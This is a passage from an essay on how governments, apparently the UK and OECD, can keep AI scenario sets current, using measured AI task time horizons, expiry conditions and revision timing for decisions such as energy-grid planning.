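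Governments can't rewrite AI scenarios that often, but they can shorten the delay before publication. The UK developed its first set in 2023, partly for a summit that November, and published it in April 2025, so AI Disappoints came out in the same year as the crash it describes. By the office's own figures, the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. At that rate, a year's delay makes the starting point too low by a factor of 16. If the horizon doubles every seven months instead, the factor is still more than three.

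A builder can estimate when a floor will need replacing:

time until the floor is passed = doubling time × log₂(floor / current level).

The OECD's stalled case was set at twice the 2025 level, so it could last for only one doubling unless progress stopped. The UK's new floor for 2030 has AI completing software tasks that take a person days, which could mean three working days, or 24 hours, at an 80 per cent success rate. The time horizon at that success rate was 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. It would reach 24 hours in early 2028 if it doubled every seven months, or in mid-2027 if it doubled every 131 days. The software part of the floor might then need replacing two or three years before 2030, although the parts about robots and judgement could last longer.

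Once a variant that a scenario hadn't included made up half of infections in the country, the hub's evaluators treated every later week of that round as invalid. AI scenarios could have similar expiry conditions, written in advance. One might be that a measured capability has passed the floor for 2030 on two separate tests, so that a single flawed benchmark couldn't force a revision. Another might be that a factor missing from the scenarios, such as a long export ban on chips, has started to determine how much computing a country can buy.

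Scenarios that expire needn't be rewritten from scratch. When a floor fails, the office could publish a new number within weeks without changing the narratives. A new cause requires more work, because it changes which futures are consistent. Frequent rewriting also causes problems for departments that have based their plans on a shared set, since two of them could disagree only because they are using different editions.

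Each new edition of the scenarios should repeat some measurements from the old one on the same scale. The UK reset its scales in 2026, which keeps the scenarios relevant but makes it hard to see how far off the first set was. If both editions had included the length of software tasks that AI can complete with an 80 per cent success rate and the share of firms using AI agents, readers could have checked the old bounds in minutes.

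Revisions should also arrive in time for the decisions they inform. If the energy ministry has to commit to grid connections in March 2028, it needs revised bounds by autumn 2027, while it can still change the plan. A revision in April 2028 would be more accurate but nearly useless for that decision. It would still help if the ministry had built in stages and had to decide later whether to add another 2 GW.
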